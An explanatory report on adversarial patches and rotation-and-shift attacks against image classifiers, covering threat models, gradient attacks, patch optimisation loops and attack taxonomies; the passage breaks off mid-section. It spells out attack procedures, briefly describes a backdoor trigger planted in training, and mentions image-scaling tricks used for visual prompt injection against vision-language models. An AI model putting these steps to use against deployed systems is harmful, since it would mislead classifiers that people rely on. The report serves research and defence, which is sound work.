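# Adversarial patches and affine-transformation attacks on image classifiers as threat models

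## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. In an affine-transformation attack, the attacker rotates, shifts, scales or shears the whole image until the classifier errs. A person can usually see either change. Most research on fooling classifiers has instead studied attacks that change every pixel by an amount too small to notice.

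Adversarial patches and affine-transformation attacks are both data-level attacks, in which the attacker changes only data (here, the image that reaches the classifier) and not the model's weights or code. How much either attack matters depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

An image classifier maps pixels to class scores. A grey-scale image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of hw numbers between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the classifier as a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits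 into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is the first class.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.4 if the first class is correct and about 2.4 if the third is. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight increased, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

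An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and the pixels free to vary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening the pixel raises the loss, a negative entry that darkening it does. The simplest use of this is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which moves every pixel at once by the same small amount ε in whichever direction hurts:

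x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why tiny changes can be enough to fool a classifier. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so an ε of only 0.007 shifts the score by more than a thousand times the average weight. The arithmetic is exact for linear models. Extending the explanation to deep networks is a hypothesis, though the method's success counts in its favour. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a well-known example in which a change of this kind turned the label of a photograph from panda to gibbon.

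Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST consists of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet is far larger. The version most researchers use, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), contains photographs in 1,000 classes. It has over a million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

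This report also refers to two kinds of network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each unit in its early layers responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels. A vision transformer, as described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the image into a grid of square tiles and processes them as a sequence, in which every tile can influence every other. These tiles are called "patches" but are unrelated to adversarial patches.

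### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace them to work on evading spam filters in the mid-2000s. Interest in images dates to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that neural networks misclassified some altered photographs that looked identical to the originals. Networks with different designs often misclassified the same altered image.

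*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that someone has designed to make a model err. Many papers use a narrower definition, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives. In this definition, x′ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and it lies within a small distance ε of a natural image x, according to a chosen distance measure. An image with a conspicuous sticker designed to fool the model meets the broad definition but, under most distance measures, not the narrow one.

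The usual distances are the ℓp norms. If an attacker changes a three-pixel image from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the differences are 0, +0.3 and −0.4.

- The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels: 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16: 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

Suppose the attacker adds 0.03 to all three pixels instead. The ℓ0 norm rises to 3, but the ℓ2 norm falls to about 0.05 and the ℓ∞ norm to 0.03, so which change is smaller depends on the norm.

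A threat model's perturbation set contains every altered version of an image that the attacker is allowed to submit. The most studied example is the ℓp ball of radius ε around an image x, which contains all images within distance ε of x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, sets the ℓ∞ limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which are eight and four levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

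Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search such a ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. For the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Add a small step α to every pixel value with a positive gradient, and subtract α where the gradient is negative.
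4. Project: if a value now differs from its original by more than ε, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Keep it between 0 and 1 as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and submit the result.

If a pixel starts at 0.50, with a perturbation limit ε of 0.10 and a step size α of 0.04, and the gradient stays positive, its value rises to 0.54, then 0.58, then 0.62, which the projection cuts to 0.60. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. For the ℓ2 norm, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and if the step leaves the ball of radius ε around the original image, the projection returns the image to the ball's surface.

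PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from ℓ∞ balls on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it does not show how well gradient search works in perturbation sets of other shapes. They also used PGD for defence in adversarial training, which attacks each training image and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version.

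### What the attacker wants and knows

Carlini and colleagues define a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. The perturbation set specifies the attacker's capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must output the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

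Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most query the model by submitting images and reading the outputs, or build the attack on other models. Query access varies in whether the model returns all the class scores or just the final label, and in how many queries the attacker can make. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes finer distinctions, listing white-box, grey-box, black-box and no-box attackers, the last having no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

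A black-box attacker can't compute the target model's gradients but can use those of a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to train a substitute using only the target's labels. They collected a small set of images, labeled them with the target model, and trained the substitute on those labels. They then made new images by shifting the old ones in the directions that changed the substitute's output fastest, labeled those with the target too, and retrained. After several rounds, they used a white-box attack on the substitute to make adversarial examples and sent these to the target. A model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

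Adversarial examples usually work less well when transferred to a network other than the one they were built on. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack cut it to 64.2% when built on a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when built on a copy without adversarial training.

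Unlike the attacks described so far, which compute a new perturbation for each image, a universal attack uses the same one for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that would flip its label, then projected the sum back into the ball. A single perturbation that changed no pixel value by more than 10 levels out of 255 changed the labels that the network VGG-F gave to 93.7% of ImageNet's validation images. A perturbation built on another network, VGG-19, changed more than 53% of labels on each of five other networks. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation beforehand, without access to the image under attack.

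An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against such attacks, citing the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Adaptive testing matters because a defence can make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, a failure known as gradient masking. Standard attacks then fail, and the defence looks strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although nearly all had already undergone some adaptive testing by their designers. No single attack would have worked on every defence, so they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

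### Three measures of success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that achieve the attacker's goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a proof that the classifier's label is correct for every member of the perturbation set.

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 30%. The attack success rate is 67% counting only those 90 images, or 70% counting all 100, with the ten it already misclassified treated as successes. Papers differ in which rate they report, so their success rates may not be comparable.

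In the same example, suppose a proof covers 20 images. The true robust accuracy, against the best possible attack, then lies between 20% and 30%. Croce and colleagues note that an attack gives only an upper bound, since a stronger one might succeed where it failed, and that a proof gives a lower bound, which is often very conservative. Some proofs are also only probabilistic. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports an approximate certified accuracy because its method establishes each guarantee only with high probability.

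*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives an idea of how well defences against small pixel changes work. Of 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard, with entries up to 2024, the most robust had 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary classifier had 99.5% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, where the attacks could change each pixel by only half as much, the 30 listed models averaged 46.69% accuracy under attack.

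### The small-perturbation convention

Until about 2017, nearly all work on adversarial examples assumed that the change to an image must be too small to notice. This assumption was practical because a tiny change cannot alter the image's true class, so any new label counts as an error without anyone checking the image. Researchers used the ℓp ball to express this limit in a form they could compute. Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018 that well over fifty papers on defences followed "standard rules" under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may add any perturbation of norm up to ε.

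"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" questions whether the rule that changes to an image must be undetectable describes any real attacker. The paper reports no compelling example of a product or service whose attacker would need an undetectable change. For instance, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past an automatic copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping.

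The ℓp norm does not track what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it gives every pixel its neighbour's value. Where black meets white, the change is the full range from 0 to 1, more than thirty times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 perturbations. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited" but defend it as a first test, because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, though passing the test does not guarantee that it will withstand them.

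Two papers from December 2017 departed from the convention. Brown and colleagues attacked classifiers with a visible patch, and Engstrom and colleagues attacked them by rotating and shifting the image.

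## What each attacker is assumed to want, know and control

An adversarial patch lets an attacker change a small part of the image in any way but leaves the rest untouched. With an affine transformation, the attacker can move every pixel but can't choose any pixel's colour. The two attacks therefore suit different kinds of attacker.

### The patch attacker's perturbation set

Take an image x and a mask m, an array of the same shape that holds 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else. If p holds the patch's pixel values, the altered image is

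x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. This is the formula that Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, use for their attack. If a three-pixel image is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 and the mask is 0, 0 and 1, the attacker submits 0.5, 0.2 and any third value they like. The patch replaces the pixels under the mask, whereas a small-perturbation attack adds to them.

The formula contains no ε, so the entries of p only have to be valid pixel values, from 0 to 1. Karmon and colleagues also tried removing this limit. An ordinary image file can't hold a pixel brighter than white, so this version assumes an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network, rather than one who controls only images. It is still useful for finding a network's blind spots, which was their aim.

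Each mask fixes the patch in one place, so the full perturbation set must cover many masks. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) define the set as every image an attacker can make with any patch contents and any mask from an allowed list. They use the opposite mask convention, with 0 inside the patch. Their main case is one square patch anywhere in the image. They assume that the defender has a cautious estimate of the patch's size, much as defences against small perturbations assume a known ε.

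Papers differ on whether the attacker chooses the patch's position. In Xiang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can put the patch wherever it does the most damage. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead placed the patch at a random position, scale and angle. They optimised its average success over these random placements and many photographs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Karmon and colleagues, in their attacks on single images, kept the patch near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object. A patch that works half the time at random positions might work nearly always at the best one, so papers that study patches of the same size can still assume attackers of quite different strength.

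Some patch attackers accept a further limit on how the patch looks. Brown and colleagues also made camouflaged patches, whose pixels had to stay close to a chosen picture, such as a tie-dye pattern.

### The affine attacker's perturbation set

An affine transformation moves the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to a new position (u′, v′):

u′ = a·u + b·v + c

v′ = d·u + e·v + f

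The six numbers form a matrix with two rows, (a, b, c) and (d, e, f). If a and e are 1 and the others are 0, nothing moves. Changing c and f shifts the image. Changing a and e by the same amount scales it. Changing b alone shears it, so that upright lines slant. Setting a and e to cos θ, b to −sin θ and d to sin θ rotates it by an angle θ.

For example, suppose an attacker rotates a 224-by-224 image by 30 degrees and shifts it 22 pixels sideways. The rotation moves the pixel at (100, 0) to (86.6, 50), and the shift moves it to (108.6, 50). Since 108.6 is not a whole pixel position, the software computes each pixel of the new image as a weighted average of the nearest original pixels (bilinear interpolation). Parts of the picture also leave the frame, and the software has to fill the empty areas, often with black.

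An attacker who could choose any values for the six numbers in an affine transformation could shrink the picture to a dot or push it out of the frame, so the threat model has to limit those numbers. To keep the altered image looking similar to the original, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, with no scaling or shear. The attacker then chooses only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, keep all six numbers and cap how far each may move from its starting value of 1 or 0.

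It is hard to tell from a cap on matrix entries what the images will look like. With a cap of 0.3, the largest pure rotation is about 17 degrees, because sin θ can't exceed 0.3. With a cap of 1.0, which Sun and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, the set includes a quarter turn and the matrix in which a, b, d and e are all zero, which erases the image. Sun and colleagues control the attack's strength through the number of steps it takes, so it may not reach these extremes. But nobody could prove a classifier robust over the whole set, because some of its matrices produce images with no correct label.

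### How large the changes are

A 32 × 32 patch covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 colour image, or 2%. The attacker chooses the patch's 3,072 colour values and one of 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. If every value under the patch flips between 0 and 1, the ℓ2 distance from the original image is √3,072, or about 55. An attacker who may change every value in the image by up to 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, can reach an ℓ2 distance of at most √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.

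| | Small changes (ℓ∞ limit of 4/255) | 32-by-32 patch | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the attacker sets | 150,528 | 3,072, plus a position | 3 |
| Share of pixels that can change | 100% | 2% | Nearly 100% |
| Largest change to one value | 0.016 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest possible ℓ2 distance | 6 | 55 | 388 |

The figures in the last row are maximums. Over a mid-grey background, no value can change by more than 0.5, so the patch's maximum drops to 28. The 388 comes from an artificial image of black and white stripes one pixel wide, which a one-pixel shift turns into its own negative. The same shift changes almost nothing in a photograph of a plain wall. The ℓ2 size of a shift therefore depends more on how much fine detail the image has than on how far it moves.

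It makes more sense to define the patch set separately than to cover patches by raising the ordinary ℓ2 limit to 55. A limit that loose would also let the attacker change every value in the image by one seventh of the full range, or about 36 levels out of 255, which is nine times the usual limit for ImageNet. A defence would then have to withstand far more than a patch attacker can do.

The number of free values also affects how an attacker searches. Trying a grid of combinations is practical with three values but infeasible with 3,072.

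### Goals, knowledge and access

| Assumption | Adversarial patch | Affine transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Part of the image, or part of the scene in front of the camera | The whole image, or the angle and position of the camera or object |
| Knowledge | Usually the weights of the target or of similar models, though queries can be enough | Queries are enough, and random attempts need no knowledge |
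| Visibility | Plain to see, but may pass for decoration | Often noticeable, rarely suspicious |
| Does the true label survive? | Yes, if the patch leaves the main object uncovered | Only within limits that depend on the classes: a 6 turned upside down is a 9 |
| Is an attacker needed? | Yes | No: tilted cameras and off-centre objects produce the same images |

Brown and colleagues wanted a targeted attack that would work in any scene. Xiang and colleagues study untargeted attacks, as do Engstrom and colleagues. An attacker who can choose only a rotation angle and a horizontal and vertical shift is limited to the wrong labels that some allowed combination produces, so a patch would be better for someone who needs a particular wrong label.

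Patch attackers usually compute gradients, either on the target or on other networks from which they hope the patch will transfer. *Sparse-RS* (2020) describes a search method that builds universal patches by querying the target, without gradients or a substitute model. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the model and its defence, because a proof has to hold against the worst case. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues compare a white-box gradient attack with a grid search and a few random draws, both of which need only queries.

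Someone using a printed patch doesn't need access to the image file. They put the patch in view of the camera before anyone takes the picture, without knowing the lighting, the camera angle or what else will be in the scene. Brown and colleagues point out that one person could compute a patch and share it online for others to print. For their rotation attacks, Engstrom and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the image and can try several versions of it. This assumption fits someone trying to upload pictures past an automatic filter, but it fits much less well for someone tilting a road sign, who gets only one angle for all the cars that pass.

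Neither attacker tries to hide the change. Brown and colleagues argue that hiding it is often unnecessary, because many models run without a person checking each input, and people who do notice a patch may mistake it for art. A rotated photograph is even less likely to look suspicious.

It is harder to say whether the true label still applies after a patch is added. A large patch can cover the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. Karmon and colleagues noticed that many of their patches contained features of the target class, such as fur or eyes, and looked a little like miniature versions of it. If a patch looks like a toaster, "toaster" is not obviously wrong, since ImageNet gives a single label to photographs that may show several things. But when Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster instead, it fooled the networks far less often than their patch did, so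 resemblance alone doesn't explain their results.

The range of rotations that preserves an image's label depends on the classes. A limit of 30 degrees keeps a 6 from becoming a 9. A quarter turn changes the meaning of an arrow on a road sign, but many satellite photographs keep their label at any angle.

Rotations and shifts also cause errors without an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues found that small random ones could cut accuracy by up to 30%. An effective patch, however, is very unlikely to occur by chance.

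### Where NIST's taxonomy puts them

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. It sorts attacks on predictive models, including image classifiers, by stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

Patch and affine attacks are both what NIST calls evasion attacks, which change an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. They take place at the deployment stage, and their goal is an integrity violation, making the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. The other goals in NIST's taxonomy are availability breakdown, which keeps people from using the system, and privacy compromise, which leaks information. The taxonomy also lists six capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test data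 or the source code, limits on control over training labels, and query access. Both attacks need control of the test data, and their black-box versions usually need query access too. Either attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of the system.

A patch attack can count as evasion under the taxonomy, even though the taxonomy describes adversarial examples as similar to the original image, for instance by some distance measure, and an image with a patch may not be. The taxonomy says only that evasion often involves minimal changes, and its examples include printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and black and white stickers that fool a road-sign classifier, both of which are similar to a printed patch. Its examples of evasion by real attackers include cropping, which usually amounts to a shift and a change of scale.

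"Control of the test data" also overstates what an attacker with a printed patch has. The attacker controls part of the scene, but the camera, the light and the distance determine which pixels reach the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks separately, as physically realizable attacks.

An ordinary PGD attack, which invisibly changes every pixel, has the same stage, goal and capability as a patch or rotation attack. It also assumes a level of knowledge that patch attackers often have. NIST's four categories therefore don't distinguish these attacks, which differ in what the attacker may submit.

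### Five kinds of permission

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers in just this way. They call the range of inputs open to an attacker the action space and describe five:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may make only changes that no person could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it in any way, provided it still shows the same thing.
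- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a genuine input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries a required content, as a spammer's email has to carry the advertisement.
- Unconstrained input: the attacker may submit anything at all.

Rotations and shifts within sensible limits are content-preserving perturbations. The attacker starts from a given image, and a person can see that the result is crooked, but it still shows the same thing. Gilmer and colleagues cite the transformations of Engstrom and colleagues as a good start on exploring this action space. The category fits less well at the extremes, since a one-pixel shift is nearly indistinguishable from the original and turning a 6 upside down does not preserve its content.

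A patch pasted into the corner of a given photograph is also content-preserving. Gilmer and colleagues liken it to their attack on MNIST digits, which changed only the background beyond a narrow margin around the strokes. Any viewer could see the changes and still recognise the digit. The attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, then the best defence on MNIST, to 0%.

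A printed patch is harder to assign to an action space because its maker doesn't start from any particular image. If the attacker must avoid making guards or passers-by suspicious, only non-suspicious inputs are allowed, and camouflage matters. If nobody is watching, the attacker is in principle unconstrained, but would then have no reason to stop at a small patch and could hold a full-size photograph of a toaster in front of the camera. Limited physical reach is usually the reason a printed patch covers only a small area, as when someone can put a sticker on a wall but can't repaint the street. Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits as largely separate from the action space, but for printed patches these limits explain most of the threat model.

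### Attacks that are easy to confuse with these

Backdoor attacks can look exactly like patch attacks once the model is in use. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it carried a special sticker, while behaving normally on ordinary signs. The sticker, called a trigger, can be almost any pattern because the attacker interfered with training to make it work. The maker of an adversarial patch must instead search for a pattern that fools a model somebody else trained honestly. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Vetting the training process can therefore prevent a backdoor, but it doesn't stop patches. A backdoor can also survive retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US sign detector for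 another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may change at most k pixels, to any values, anywhere in the image. A 32-by-32 patch is a special case with k equal to 1,024 and all the pixels in one block. Keeping the pixels in a block leaves far fewer possible locations. On a 224-by-224 image, the patch can go in 37,249 positions, while even two free pixels can be placed in about 1.26 billion ways. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes every few-pixel attack as a search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. The current standard test combines three attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. A proof that covered any 1,024 changed pixels would also cover the patch, but a proof for the patch would not cover scattered pixels. Scattered pixels are of little use to an attacker who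 has to print the changes, since a camera would have to record each dot in exactly the right place.

Smooth warps move pixels as affine transformations do, but each pixel gets its own displacement. A warp of a 224-by-224 image therefore has 100,352 free values, where an affine transformation has three or six. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced the attack, replacing the ℓp limit with a penalty on local distortion, which keeps neighbouring pixels moving together. A classifier that resists warps may not resist affine transformations, even though every affine transformation is also a warp. When Sun and colleagues trained networks more strongly against PGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the photograph dataset Caltech-256, resistance to warps rose steadily, while resistance to their affine attack tended to fall. They observed that the warps mostly rearranged pixels locally,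 near sharp changes of colour, and left the overall shape alone.

Random corruptions such as noise, blur and accidental tilt involve no attacker. Tekeste and colleagues distinguish robustness to natural changes of this kind from robustness to a malicious worst case. Random and malicious rotations can produce the same images and differ only in how the rotation is chosen. Suppose a classifier errs on one in ten of the allowed rotations of every image. Its accuracy is 90% if the rotations are random. An attacker who draws ten random rotations of each image and keeps the worst reduces it to about 35%, and one who can try every rotation reduces it to zero. Good accuracy on randomly tilted photographs is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who chooses the tilt.

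Image-scaling attacks involve a change of size, as some affine attacks do, but the victim's own software does the resizing. Classifiers usually need inputs of a fixed size, so a program shrinks larger images first. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made an image 672 pixels wide that looked like a sheep, but looked like a wolf when a program shrank it to 224. The simplest way to shrink an image to a third of its width is to keep one column of pixels in three. An attacker who knows which columns are kept can put the wolf's pixels in those and leave the sheep in the others.

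The classifier is correct, because the image it receives does show a wolf. The attack works whatever model receives the resized image, and Xiao and colleagues stress that it exploits a weakness in the scaling method, not a coding bug. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues traced the cause to how resizing software combines downsampling with the averaging of neighbouring pixels, and developed a defence that prevents all variants of the attack.

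Image scaling is still a problem, though. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) found several commercial AI systems in which shrinking an image revealed content that users couldn't see at full size. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that downsampling can still change what closed-source vision-language models read in an image. The remedies are to resize more carefully, refuse oversized images or show users what the model receives, since training the classifier differently would not help.

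### Are these threat models toy games?

Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences have mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. One of their examples is an attacker, often used to motivate papers, who makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. This attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any distance, and already happens. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign. Self-driving cars have to cope with fallen and missing signs anyway.

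The criticism that attackers have easier options is aimed at small perturbations, but it also applies to patches, since covering an object with a bag is easier than computing an adversarial sticker. A patch makes sense for an attacker who has ruled out simpler methods, perhaps because they can't reach the object or have to avoid alarming people nearby.

This objection doesn't apply to rotations because they are so easy to carry out, but other attacks are just as easy. An attacker who isn't tied to a particular image can submit unaltered photographs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. They also tried drawing a line at a random angle across MNIST digits, and the median number of queries needed to find an error was six.

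One of the paper's authors, Ian Goodfellow, partly disagrees with it. He argues in a footnote that research on small perturbations can be useful basic research that may later benefit security. Elsewhere he adds that the number of errors a classifier makes usually matters less for security than whether the errors are easy to find, shared by many models and repeatable by an attacker. By that standard, a universal patch deserves attention even if nobody has yet used one, because a single printed pattern can cause the same error repeatedly. A harmful rotation is easy to find, but the angle that works for one photograph may not work for another.

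Restricted games are useful test cases because everyone can measure the same thing and compare results. Researchers also hoped that a solution to the small-perturbation game would carry over to other attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that hasn't happened, because the best defences in effect optimise for the test itself. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that resistance to small pixel changes did not bring resistance to rotations and shifts. This is a good reason to test patches and rotations separately, and to doubt that a classifier which passes those tests would withstand other attacks.

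Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who claims a security benefit to name at least one real system with a plausible attacker. For affine transformations, illegal streamers who crop their video are plausible attackers. For patches, their closest scenario is a person banned from a building who has to get past both a face-recognition camera and human guards. The guards insist on uncovered faces, which rules out a mask, but they might allow a small printed pattern.

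## Digital experiments with adversarial patches

In a digital experiment, researchers paste a patch into an image file, so the classifier receives exactly the pixel values they computed, unaltered by printing, lighting or a camera. These tests are easy to repeat over thousands of images, so they give the most precise figures on how large a patch has to be to fool the classifier and how much the attacker has to know about it.

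### Building a universal patch

To build a targeted patch that works in any scene, Brown and colleagues start from a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t), which takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation combined with a change of scale. The operator transforms the patch and then pastes it into the image at l. The patch they look for is

p̂ = arg maxₚ E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

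where ŷ is the target label, such as "toaster", and E is the average over random training photographs, locations and transformations. This is expectation over transformation written as a formula. Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal. Averaging over locations and transformations makes it keep working after a shift, a turn or a change of size.

Averaging the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, can change which patch scores higher. Suppose patch A gives "toaster" a probability of 0.9 in three placements and 0.01 in a fourth, while patch B gives it 0.4 in all four. A has the higher average probability, 0.68 against 0.4, but B has the higher average logarithm, −0.92 against −1.23. The formula therefore favours patches that work tolerably everywhere over patches that work very well in most places and fail in the rest.

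Nobody can compute the average over every possible placement, so the program estimates it from random samples. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, spell out the loop for a patch that has to fool several networks at once:

1. Fill the patch with random pixel values.
2. Draw a random rotation and shift, apply them to the patch and paste it into a training image.
3. Run the image through each network and compute the cross-entropy loss for the target label.
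4. Compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and add the gradients up.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other training images, then move every patch pixel a little in the direction that lowers the total loss.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

Lowering this loss raises the logarithm in Brown and colleagues' formula. Step 4 works because rotating and pasting are smooth operations. Each patch pixel affects the loss only through the image pixels it lands on, so the program can trace the gradient back through those pixels to the patch.

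To camouflage a patch, Brown and colleagues add the constraint ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε, which keeps every pixel value less than ε away from its value in p_orig, the picture that the patch should resemble. This is the usual small-perturbation limit, applied to the patch alone. They made their tie-dye patch slightly differently, by minimising the ℓ2 distance to the tie-dye pattern and cutting the patch to the shape of a peace sign.

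### How large the first patches had to be

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one white-box patch on all five and tested it on the same five, and they trained others on a single network. To test transfer, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. At each patch size, they pasted the patch into 400 random test images at random positions. Their control was a photograph of a real toaster.

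The success rates appear only on a graph, so numbers taken from it are approximate. Karmon and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month later, took the graph to show that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and that a disguised patch must cover about 35%. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, those areas equal squares with sides of about 71 and 133 pixels. Each point is based on 400 images, so a rate of 90% could be off by about 3 percentage points either way by chance, and a rate of 50% by about 5.

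Fooling a network that the patch had not been trained on was harder. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchAttack* that patches trained on four networks did not fool the fifth at a high rate when they covered less than 10% of the image. Brown and colleagues stress that their patch had a difficult task. They compare it with an attack that made a model misclassify most 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images by changing one pixel in each, or 0.1% of the image. That attacker knew the model, computed a new change for each image and accepted any wrong label.

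### A 2% patch beside the object

The claim that a patch covering 2% of an image is enough to fool a classifier comes from Karmon and colleagues, though it is sometimes credited to Brown and colleagues. Karmon's group attacked Inception v3 with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299.

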